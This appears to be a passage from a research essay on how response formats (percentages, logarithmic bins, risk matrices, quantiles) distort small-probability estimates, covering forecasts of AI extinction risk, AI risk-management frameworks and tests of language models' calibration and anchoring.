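| Percentage | The same ten, written as percentages | The examples, compared with the baseline |
| "1 in X" | Ten fairly common events | The rarity of the examples, compared with "1 in X" and the original ten |
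| "X in a million" | None | The pull of whole numbers from 1 to 99, compared with the baseline |

Someone who writes "5" out of habit reports 5% on the first version and 5 in a million on the last, so much lower estimates on the last version would suggest that people choose a comfortable number and pay too little attention to the units. The fourth version needs a matching group that sees "1 in X" with the original examples. Comparing the two groups would show whether a list of common events keeps estimates high.

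New respondents are important because the people in the follow-up had already answered once. Asking them again, this time with a list of rare events, could have led them to think their first answers were too high.

### Whether experts and superforecasters would do the same

By September 2024, the institute had not tested the reference examples on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the format had probably affected both groups less than it affected the public. Most experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

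A critic agreed that the new format would affect superforecasters and experts less than the public, but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates of AI-caused extinction by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both shifts would be smaller than the public's. Yet the superforecasters' estimate would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Experts would go from eight times as pessimistic as superforecasters to slightly more optimistic.

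Superforecasters in the tournament could use very small percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. For 2100, the highest estimate among 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But this is weak evidence that superforecasters would be immune, because the public had also given tiny percentages for 2030 and still changed its answers for 2100.

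Experts' prior views are somewhat better evidence that their forecasts would stay the same on a different scale. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to move either experts or superforecasters towards the other group's view. People who keep a number through months of argument may also repeat it on a new form. But a change of scale could still influence them, because someone might firmly believe that AI is dangerous without having a firm preference between 3% and 0.03%.

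How much agreement the tournament produced depends on the scale used to measure it. Karger reported that the median forecast for AI-caused extinction fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrank by about half in percentage points but by only 17% on a logarithmic scale, because the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

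General skill with probability offers limited protection against misjudging low probabilities. In a 1948 experiment by Preston and Baratta, university staff, mostly professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology, overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, just as students did. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to critics of forecasting tournaments, acknowledges that it is unclear how much the methods behind superforecasting improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. Superforecasters earn that title mainly on questions that resolve within a couple of years and whose outcomes aren't extremely unlikely. Checking someone's calibration at 1 in a million would take millions of forecasts.

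Experts' and superforecasters' estimates would probably shift less than the public's, but they might still shift by a factor of ten or more. The institute could test this by randomly assigning members of each group to the percentage form or the form with examples, ideally using people who have never published an estimate.

### Aids for judging small probabilities

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a precautionary argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat a catastrophe estimated at 0.000001% as though its chance were 0.001%. The argument is stronger if people confuse the two in both directions. A reader replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, so raising every tiny estimate would often increase an existing overestimate.

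The institute planned to test comparison with known risks, among other methods. Before asking for a number, a researcher asks whether the event is more or less likely than, say, a death from lightning. In the 2024 interview, Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she decided that sting deaths were probably more common and changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000.

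Rodriguez's first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of 1.4. Her second guess also went past the lightning figure, so she seems to have used that figure as information and not merely drifted towards it. One person's success proves little, as Karger acknowledged, but it shows why an aid that lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk could still improve other forecasts. Rodriguez knew something about allergies and lightning that helped her compare the two, whereas nobody has similar experience of human extinction.

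Another proposal is to ask for the order of magnitude first, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then for a more exact figure. This replaces examples with logarithmic bins, so the biases described in the earlier sections could return. The middle of the form is 1 in 1,000 if the bins run from certainty to 1 in a million, but about 1 in 32,000 if they run to 1 in a billion. If respondents always chose the middle, the wider range would lower their estimates by a factor of 32, although the question is the same. The design would be safer if researchers randomly varied the lowest bin.

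Health researchers have tried enlarging the bottom of the scale instead. In *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (2000), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues studied a line from 0% to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over its lowest part. The magnified section shows probabilities below 1% on a logarithmic scale, which leaves room to mark a chance of 1 in 10,000. The drawing could also lead people to think the answer belongs in that section. To tell whether the scale measures beliefs better or only prompts lower answers, researchers would need to test it on common events as well as rare ones and compare the answers with known frequencies.

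Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list more detailed response scales as one of the methods that make forecasts of geopolitical events more accurate. This is a good reason not to limit forecasters to a few broad categories, but it doesn't establish that people can use the extra distinctions between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, where they have far less feedback.

Wide bins on a percentage scale are a poor choice for small risks. With bins 20 percentage points wide, an answer of 1 in 15 million counts the same as one of 19%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that asked for the probability of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% bin, and the mean was 50.5%. A similar question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which let people write any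 number, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The difference in format may have contributed to the gap, but so may the audience's interest in the subject, a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

Breaking a disaster into steps or causes, as readers of the institute's plans suggested for extinction, can push estimates in either direction. Support theory predicts that naming more causes will raise the total, as it did in the fault-tree experiment. But people judge an outcome less likely when they learn the low probability of each pathway to it, a pattern known as the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers contributed much of this effect in the original experiments. A small group couldn't explain the institute's result in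 the same way, because moving a median so far requires a change in about half of the sample's answers.

Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the question is about 2100, so in the tournament the institute also paid people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which this worked about as well as paying for accuracy on short-term questions, and better than offering no incentive. But if the percentage format inflates everyone's answers about extinction risk, this method rewards the people who best predict the inflated answers.

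Researchers can still test these aids on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said that a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was doing this for low and middling probabilities. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts among the first few hundred people, though he cautioned that the finding might not hold up. Morris also describes plans to have well-paid top forecasters judge events in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. Forecasting these events would be more like forecasting extinction than forecasting lightning deaths is, because forecasters couldn't look up a death rate, but they would still be reasoning about a world with rules fixed in advance.

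### Risk matrices and range compression

Companies and governments often rate risks with a risk matrix, which doesn't require an exact probability. The matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood on one axis and levels of severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety management standards similarly define the level of risk by combining the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. When each level of likelihood and severity covers one order of magnitude, the matrix is a set of logarithmic bins in two dimensions.

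Louis Anthony Cox criticised these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), partly for range compression, which means giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

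This can happen even with logarithmic levels. Suppose a risk's rating is the sum of its likelihood level and its severity level. Likelihood level 2 covers annual probabilities from 0.1% to 1%, likelihood level 3 covers 1% to 10%, and severity level 2 covers 100 to 1,000 deaths.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 0.9% (level 2) | 1.1% (level 3) |
| Deaths if it happens | 900 (level 2) | 110 (level 2) |
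| Rating | 4 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 8.1 | 1.2 |

Risk B gets the higher rating, although Risk A has nearly seven times as many expected deaths. Risk A is near the top of both its levels, while Risk B is just above the bottom of both its levels.

Levels one order of magnitude wide limit such mistakes. Two risks with the same rating can differ by up to a factor of 100. If the ratings are one apart, the lower-rated risk can be up to ten times as large as the higher-rated one. If they are two or more apart, the order is always right. For risks spread evenly within their cells on a logarithmic scale, the order is wrong in 1 in 24 comparisons between ratings one apart.

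A linear scale with equal steps doesn't limit the error in this way. With five likelihood levels of 20 percentage points each and five severity levels of 2,000 deaths each, a 0.001% chance of 9,000 deaths has likelihood level 1 and severity level 5, which add up to a rating of 6. A 19% chance of 1,900 deaths has level 1 on both, for a rating of 2. The second risk has about 4,000 times as many expected deaths, and the error could be even larger if the first risk were less likely.

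Levine defended logarithmic axes for risk matrices in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). The main argument for them is that risks with equal expected harm lie along a straight diagonal, so the cells on each diagonal can share a rating. The diagonals are straight because taking logarithms turns the product of probability and severity into a sum. On linear axes, the lines of equal harm are curves that cut across the cells.

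Cox showed that a matrix can perform worse than random choice when more severe risks are also less likely. He considered this the most serious problem, and logarithmic axes don't solve it. Disasters often follow this pattern. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times rarer, all the risks lie on or near one diagonal, and a logarithmic matrix gives nearly all of them the same or neighbouring ratings. The remaining differences in rank may come from which side of a boundary each risk happens to fall on.

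Narrower levels would help if the assessors knew the inputs well. Making each level half an order of magnitude wide would reduce the largest difference within a cell from 100-fold to tenfold. But an assessor who can't choose between 5% and 1 in 15 million gains nothing from finer boundaries. The rating also assumes that expected harm is what matters, but many people would consider human extinction worse than a proportional number of separate deaths.

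### Levels in AI risk frameworks

Several proposals for managing AI risk use levels of this kind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels a factor of ten apart, each with an everyday example to help assessors understand it. The framework combines likelihood with severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors also trace the steps from an AI system's properties to the resulting harm and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook, so readers can check how they reached the final level.

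A drop like the one in the public survey would move an assessor's answer by almost six likelihood levels. The everyday examples might prevent this by giving everyone the same idea of what each level means, but they might also cause it, since the institute's follow-up used a similar list. The framework's examples cover every level, so they should draw less attention to the bottom of the list than a few striking rare events would. Giving only some assessors the examples and comparing their answers with the others' would show which effect is larger.

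*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes graded scales for severity, with 0 to 10 deaths as the first level and 11 to 100 as the second. If each level's limit is ten times the last, it takes seven levels to reach 10 million deaths, the upper figure in the paper's example. Accidents that kill nobody have no place on a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm, so the first level groups them with accidents that kill ten people. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would cause about 80 times as many deaths as the top level's limit. If an organisation added one open-ended level for everything above 10 million deaths, that disaster and human extinction would get the same severity rating.

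Other frameworks multiply scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's formula, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give a score between 1 and 64. That maximum would fit three scores from 1 to 4. If each step on every scale stood for a factor of ten, multiplying the scores could rank hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with scores of 1, 4 and 4 would get 16, and one with scores of 2, 3 and 3 would get 18. Adding the scores would give the right order, with totals of 9 and 8, because the first hazard would be ten times worse. Multiplying can make sense if the steps represent equal amounts instead of equal ratios, but then four levels can't separate a 1% risk from a 1 in a million risk.

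Better evidence would make assessors less dependent on rating scales, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes AI risk modelling as nascent compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries. Assessors have to combine incident reports, usage data, tests of a model's abilities and studies of how much it helps people cause harm, and may reasonably end up unsure by several orders of magnitude.

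When an assessor is unsure which level of a logarithmic scale applies, choosing one in the middle hides the uncertainty and can greatly understate the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks that 5% and 1 in 15 million are equally credible estimates of the same probability. Their average is 2.5%, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 17,000, more than 400 times lower. Recording a probability for each level would show the 50% chance that the risk is as high as 5%, which accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

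## Tests of language models on scales and numerical ranges

Language models now produce many numerical forecasts. Researchers usually ask them for probabilities and confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and rarely check whether the answers would differ on another scale.

### Confidence ratings on different scales

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number between a lower limit, meaning no confidence, and an upper limit, meaning certainty. They tested a seventh model only in the comparison of scales that start at 0.

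On the standard 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

The table shows how informative the ratings were for four of the models. A score of 1 means the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's ability allowed, and 0 means they carried no information about which answers were right.

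| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLaMA-4-Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 20 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 3 to 38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale. Raising the lower limit of the standard scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made every model tested perform worse. The ratings bunched near the top of the new range instead of spreading across it. GPT-5.2's most common rating on the standard scale was 95. On a scale from 60 to 100, the same confidence would be a rating of 98, and a rating of 95 would mean only 87.5%.

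Some of that drop may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang counted a rating as confident only if it lay more than 90% (or, in a second version, 95%) of the way up the scale. A rating of 95 passes the 90% cut-off on the standard scale but fails it on the 60–100 scale. A model that gave exactly the same ratings on both scales could therefore score lower on the 60–100 scale, even though its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. Comparing only the order of the ratings would avoid this.

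On the 3–38 scale, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, although they are only seven of the 36 permitted numbers. Dai and Wang attribute this preference to how often such numbers appear in the models' training text. Between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the scale's limits.

A shorter scale can also make answers worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems in which Bayes' rule determines the right probability, and varied the response range from 0–7 to 0–100. With shorter ranges, the models copied percentages from the problem much less often, but their answers were further from the right probability. This is compatible with the advantage of the 0–20 scale, because a rating can separate right answers from wrong ones without being an accurate probability.

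### Prediction intervals and large quantities

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known only after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search a collection of older news articles before giving a range meant to contain the answer 90% of the time. Ranges from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from DeepSeek v3.2, the worst, did so 61.5% of the time.

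Three of the models also gave 80%, 90% and 95% intervals when they had background information instead of a search tool. At every level, all three models' intervals contained the truth less often than the stated percentage, and the shortfall grew with the level requested. Their 90% intervals contained the truth between 63% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In the main test, the share of GPT-5.4's intervals that contained the truth fell from 75.3% to 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level.

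The intervals missed the true value more often for larger quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' less than 50%.

Qin and Andriushchenko scored the intervals on a logarithmic scale so that the largest quantities wouldn't dominate the average. The score for a 90% interval is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit, plus a penalty of 20 times the logarithmic distance from the interval to the truth if the interval misses. Lower scores are better. An interval from 100,000 to 1 million scores 2.3 if it contains the truth, but 16.2 if the truth is 2 million. Most models averaged more than 10 for quantities above 100,000.

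Questions with large answers may be harder, so the size of the numbers may not be the cause. Asking the same question with the answer in people and in thousands of people, each time in a new conversation, would show whether the size of the number matters by itself. The intervals were also free-form, so they can't show what effect bins would have.

### Five quantiles in a simulated world

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used the strategy game Freeciv to create questions that they could score immediately. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast how many cities, how many technologies or how much gold a civilisation would have between 30 and 210 turns later. The models gave 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles for each of the 2,310 questions of this kind.

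The average error of nine selected models was 4.8 times as large at the longest horizon as at the shortest. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of the outcomes for gold at the two longest horizons fell below the 10% quantile, so the quantile format didn't prevent a serious underestimate of the chance of collapse.

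In a pilot, ten people answered 24 of the continuous questions by spreading probability over five bins. Their averaged forecast had an error of 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 for equal probabilities in every bin. A confident forecast that is often wrong can have the same error, so this result doesn't show that people gave equal probabilities. The models answered in a different format, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the format from the difference between people and models.

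Researchers could use the game to compare question formats directly, because it includes both yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities, and questions about the number of cities. They could check whether a model's yes-or-no answer agrees with its quantiles for the number of cities.

### Merging options and asking about them separately

The most direct tests of partition dependence in models use non-numerical categories. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) studied models that take an image and return a probability for each of several listed answers. In one example, the smallest model gave a 98% probability that a guitar was at the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option a probability of 31%.

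Across 3,427 merged options, that model gave a merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than its parts combined. The gap was 5.4 points for the largest of the five language models. These gaps are in the same direction as partition dependence in people, but a pull towards equal probabilities can't explain the guitar example. In Clemen and Ulu's linear model, a merged option always gets more than either of its parts would get separately. In 31% of cases, however, the smallest language model gave the merged option at least five points less than its more likely part.

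Noh and colleagues found that the average of the parts' scores predicted the merged option's score better than the sum did. The model may be judging how well the whole phrase fits the picture, and a wrong alternative would make it fit less well. Training on regrouped questions cut the average mismatch between the two versions from 14.8 to 5.8 points, while asking about each option separately cut it only to 11.6.

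In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, about three labels (X, Y and Z) separately, when exactly one was correct. Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 114% on average. If each yes-or-no question has an ignorance prior of 1/2, this total implies that Jev's answers put a weight λ of 0.28 on that prior. With that weight, its probabilities for "either X or Y" should be 4.7 percentage points too low on average, and they were 4.3 points too low. Its probabilities for "not Z", which describes the same event, should be too low by the same amount, but they were slightly too high.

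The probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, added up to only 71%, which no positive λ can produce. The results also did not fit support theory, which predicts that spelling out the possibilities raises the probability. Both models gave "either X or Y" less probability than "not Z". Qwen's bias also depended on how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 74% when they were calculated from its next-word probabilities, and to 105% when the model wrote them out.

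*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared the probabilities given to broad categories with those given to the narrow categories inside them, which is similar to comparing wide bins with narrow ones. Making the two sets of answers agree would have required moving between 22% and 35% of the probability for Jev, and between 42% and 69% for Laya, a model with about 421 million parameters. One of the three datasets divides customer requests into ten areas with 15 types each. An ignorance prior, which spreads probability evenly over the options, gives each area 10% whether the options are the ten areas or the 150 types, so it can't explain the disagreement on that dataset.

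### Anchors in numerical questions

Jhang also measured anchoring on a logarithmic scale. The models estimated 50 factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or too low, which the prompt described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. When asked directly, the small model Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates were 2.2 times as large after the high number as after the low one. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

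These low figures don't prove that newer models are immune to anchoring. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many pilot questions correctly that Jhang treated its anchoring results as only descriptive. The two anchors were also only about a third of an order of magnitude apart, and a model with no information about the answer might react very differently to anchors of 10^23 and 10^41 FLOP. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites Owusu and Feldman's finding that less confident models are susceptible even when they are accurate.

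When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that no remedy removed anchoring completely, although reasoning reduced it most.

Warning a model about biases may do little to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. A warning about anchoring produced forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did, but it didn't improve accuracy, and neither did a warning about round numbers.

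### A test with logarithmic bins

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the logarithmic bins shown to language models. A researcher could run such a test with the two FLOP grids from the earlier example, whose closed bins cover 10^24 to 10^32 and 10^28 to 10^36. Each query would start a new conversation and show one grid, chosen at random. The main outcome would be the total probability the model assigns above 10^32, which is a bin boundary on both grids.

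If a model's answers to one question had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 200 queries per grid would give the difference between two grids' average answers a standard error of one point. This would be enough to detect both the three-point shift that Suleymanov's power model predicted in the example and the linear model's ten-point shift. The researcher should let the model's answers vary randomly, as they do in normal use, because a setting that always selects the most likely next word would return nearly the same answer 200 times. To learn about more than one question, the researcher would also need to test dozens of quantities, including some with known answers.

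Moving the grid changes both its limits and the number of bins above 10^32. Another pair of forms could keep the outer limits at 10^24 and 10^36 and have eight bins each:

| Form | Limits of the closed bins (powers of ten) | Bins above 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Low values split | 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 32, 36 | 2 of 8 |
| High values split | 24, 28, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36 | 5 of 8 |

With a λ of 0.3, the second form would raise the reported chance of exceeding 10^32 by 11 percentage points. If moving the grid changed the answers but these two forms didn't, the cause would be the scale's limits or centre rather than the number of bins.

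Several checks would make the results easier to interpret:

- Tell the model in some queries that a computer chose the limits at random, to check whether it treats the grid as information.
- Ask for an estimate without bins. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which asks for a lower and an upper bound and then for the square root of their product.
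- Ask about each bin separately as well as all at once. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that separate questions produced better distributions.
- Look for rounding. A model that writes only multiples of five can't give an unlikely bin 1%, and if it writes 5% instead, its answers will look like a pull towards equal probabilities.

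### Why the results would not be evidence about people

Unlike a survey respondent, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of the previous grid, so such a test could measure the effect for a single model and question. Anyone who uses that model's forecasts could then choose an answer format that affects the forecasts less, or average the model's answers over several grids.

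The size of the effect would apply only to the model, prompt and method of obtaining probabilities used in the test. A thousand queries to one model also don't represent a thousand people with different knowledge and opinions.

Similar results in people and models could have different causes. Models learn from human writing that includes descriptions of famous anchoring experiments, so a model might repeat a memorized result. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used alternative questions to reduce this risk and still found mostly positive anchoring effects in six models, though the size of the effects varied widely.

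The existing tests also show clear differences between models and people. Dai and Wang's models did best with 21 possible ratings, whereas the research on people that they cite favours five to seven. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models' probabilities for pairs of opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", came closer to adding up to 100% than people's did. Tests on models can still help researchers find confusing wording or choose which grids to compare in a human experiment, but researchers need people's answers to measure how strongly those grids affect people.

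## Trials of alternatives to fixed bins

Forecasters can avoid fixed bins by giving quantiles, building bins around their own limits, repeatedly choosing between two ranges, or drawing a curve. Researchers have tested all of these, but they measured different things, so a format that did well in one trial may have done badly on another measure. The trials of people's judgments described here used ordinary quantities such as temperatures and inflation rates, so any conclusions about answers in powers of ten are inferences from those results.

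### Quantiles and the reliability of scores

Zhu and colleagues compared bins with quantiles in five surveys of 1,147 people in total. The surveys had 36 forecasting questions in total, all about continuous quantities, and people answered with either five bins or five quantiles.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how well each format identifies skilled forecasters. In the first of their five surveys, each person answered one set of six questions using quantiles and another set of six using bins. The last survey repeated both sets with the formats swapped, so each person used a given format on different questions in the two surveys. People's accuracy scores in the two surveys correlated at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins.

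Scores from the three middle surveys also predicted accuracy in the first and last surveys better for quantiles than for bins, explaining 66% of the variation in quantile scores and 17% of the variation in bin scores. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for bins.

Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasts to find out why. When the outcome was expected, the bin scores were close together, so they revealed little about skill. When it was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had put an extreme probability on the right bin by luck could get a perfect score. Using five bins also hides differences between forecasters. On the question about the dollar's value in rubles, someone certain of 96 and someone certain of 120 would both have put all their probability in the top bin.

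These results are good evidence that quantiles are better for finding talented forecasters, but they don't show that quantile forecasts are less biased, because someone whose intervals are always too narrow can get consistently poor scores. The two formats also used different accuracy scores, so comparing the scores can't show which format's forecasts were closer to the truth.

The quantile format caused more errors too. Some people's five values didn't rise from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. A few listed them in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as though they were describing the height of a bell curve. A form could reject such answers, but people might then rearrange their numbers without understanding the question.

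*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper that shares an author with Zhu's study, tested fixed values against fixed probabilities. Participants either judged the probability of falling below a given value or found the value that matched a probability shown on a wheel. The first method, which fixes the values, was slightly but consistently better. Its answers were more often in the right order, and the quantiles estimated from them were more accurate and precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

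The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that people have more trouble keeping quantiles in order, and only Zhu and colleagues tested how reliably the scores identify skill. The fixed-value method of Abbas and colleagues also differs from a form with many bins, because each question about falling below a value has only two possible outcomes. So there are no extra bins to lead people to put more probability on one part of the scale.

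For a quantity such as training compute, forecasters could give quantiles as exponents, writing 27.5 instead of 3 × 10^27. This would remove the fixed bins and make it easier to spot quantiles in the wrong order. But an error of one in the exponent changes the answer tenfold, so the form should also show each answer as an ordinary quantity or a familiar comparison.

### Why filling in bins can improve calibration

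The best argument against the quantile format is that people who state intervals directly tend to make them too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko found that language models do the same. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) proposed having people assign probabilities to bins that cover the whole range of possible values.

In their first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. One format had nine bins, from below 40°F to 110°F or above. To turn a bin forecast into a 90% interval, the researchers started with the most likely bin and added neighbouring bins until their combined probability reached 90%.

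| Format | Intervals that contained the actual temperature | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 73.8% | 23.6°F |
| Separate 5% and 95% quantiles | 73.8% | 33.2°F |
| Nine bins | 88.3% | 31.8°F |

The widths of the quantile intervals varied nearly twice as much from person to person as the widths of the bin intervals, so some were much wider than necessary and others were too narrow. Both kinds of interval were equally wide on average, so average width wasn't the whole explanation for the difference in results. The bins also didn't give people a better idea of the temperature, since the midpoints of the bin intervals were no closer to the truth.

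In a second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. When people stated 90% intervals directly, the intervals contained the actual temperature only 29% of the time, compared with 74% for intervals calculated from bins. The bin forms covered either 100 or 200 degrees and had either 10 or 20 closed bins, plus one open-ended bin at each end. All four versions did better than direct intervals. Their success rates didn't differ significantly from one another, though each group had only about 23 people.

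The total range and the number of bins both had significant effects on the widths of the intervals. But when the bins stayed ten degrees wide, doubling the range left the average interval about the same, at 33.4 degrees on the shorter scale and 33.5 on the longer one. This suggests that bin width mattered rather than the total range, as it did when researchers stretched the inflation scale.

The comparison is also evidence against a strong bias towards giving every bin the same probability. Doubling the range added ten bins at very low or high temperatures, which should have widened the forecasts under Clemen and Ulu's linear model. People may have left the added bins empty because they knew that such temperatures were very unlikely in Washington. Forecasters would find it much harder to rule out bins on a scale of FLOP.

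The scales also happened to be centred near the actual temperatures, so any preference for the middle of the form would have made the forecasts look better. Both Washington scales were centred on 34.5°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. The closed bins in Pittsburgh were centred on about 75°F, and the actual temperatures were between 67°F and 73°F. A third experiment, which also tested values further from the middle, again found less overprecision with bins.

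### When two errors cancel

The success of bins in these experiments is compatible with the evidence that bins distort forecasts. Haran and colleagues compared forecasts with the truth, while most experiments on partition dependence compare forecasts made on different forms. If people's forecasts start out too narrow, almost anything that spreads them out, including a bias, will improve calibration.

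Suppose a forecaster's belief about training compute is a bell curve centred on 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The forecaster is overconfident, because the real uncertainty is better described by a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for forms with six closed bins and two open-ended ones, assuming the linear model holds with a λ of 0.15.

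| How the forecaster answers | 90% interval (FLOP) | How often the interval would contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| States the interval directly | 10^26.4 to 10^29.6 | 59% |
| Bins two orders wide, centred on 10^28 | 10^24.7 to 10^31.3 | 91% |
| Bins four orders wide, centred on 10^28 | 10^22.7 to 10^33.3 | 99% |
| Bins two orders wide, centred on 10^32 | 10^26.1 to 10^34.7 | 83% |

The forecaster knows no more in the second row than in the first, although the second row looks excellently calibrated. An organiser who tested only the second form would conclude that bins had eliminated the overconfidence. Doubling the width of the bins makes the interval far too wide. Moving the grid upward produces an interval that is too low in only about one case in 2,500 and too high in about one in six.

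It would be better to get people to think about the whole range without letting the bins determine how they distribute probability. Haran and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. After people had filled in bins, they also considered a broader range of values when they gave ordinary 90% intervals. A compute survey could likewise put a discussion of very low and very high requirements before the request for quantiles. The numbers in the discussion could still anchor people's answers, so the survey should vary them.

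Other ways of widening intervals have had mixed results. As Haran and colleagues recount, Soll and Klayman (2004) modestly reduced overprecision by asking people for the two ends of an interval separately. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) showed people an interval, asked how likely it was to contain the answer, and adjusted its width until the probability they gave matched the intended confidence. This also reduced overprecision, but people's intervals were too narrow again when they returned to the usual format.

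### Starting from the respondent's own numbers

Another option is to let forecasters set the scale. In an online tool from the University of Nottingham, users enter a lower and an upper limit, then either place chips in bins between them or give quartiles. The instructions recommend a small range if the user is certain the quantity won't fall outside it. This suits people who can judge the limits well, but overconfident people may exclude the true value before they assign any probabilities.

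For compute, forecasters should enter their limits as exponents of ten. Limits of 24 and 34, for example, would give ten bins of one order of magnitude each. The form could then easily add a few orders of magnitude beyond each limit and let forecasters reconsider their limits.

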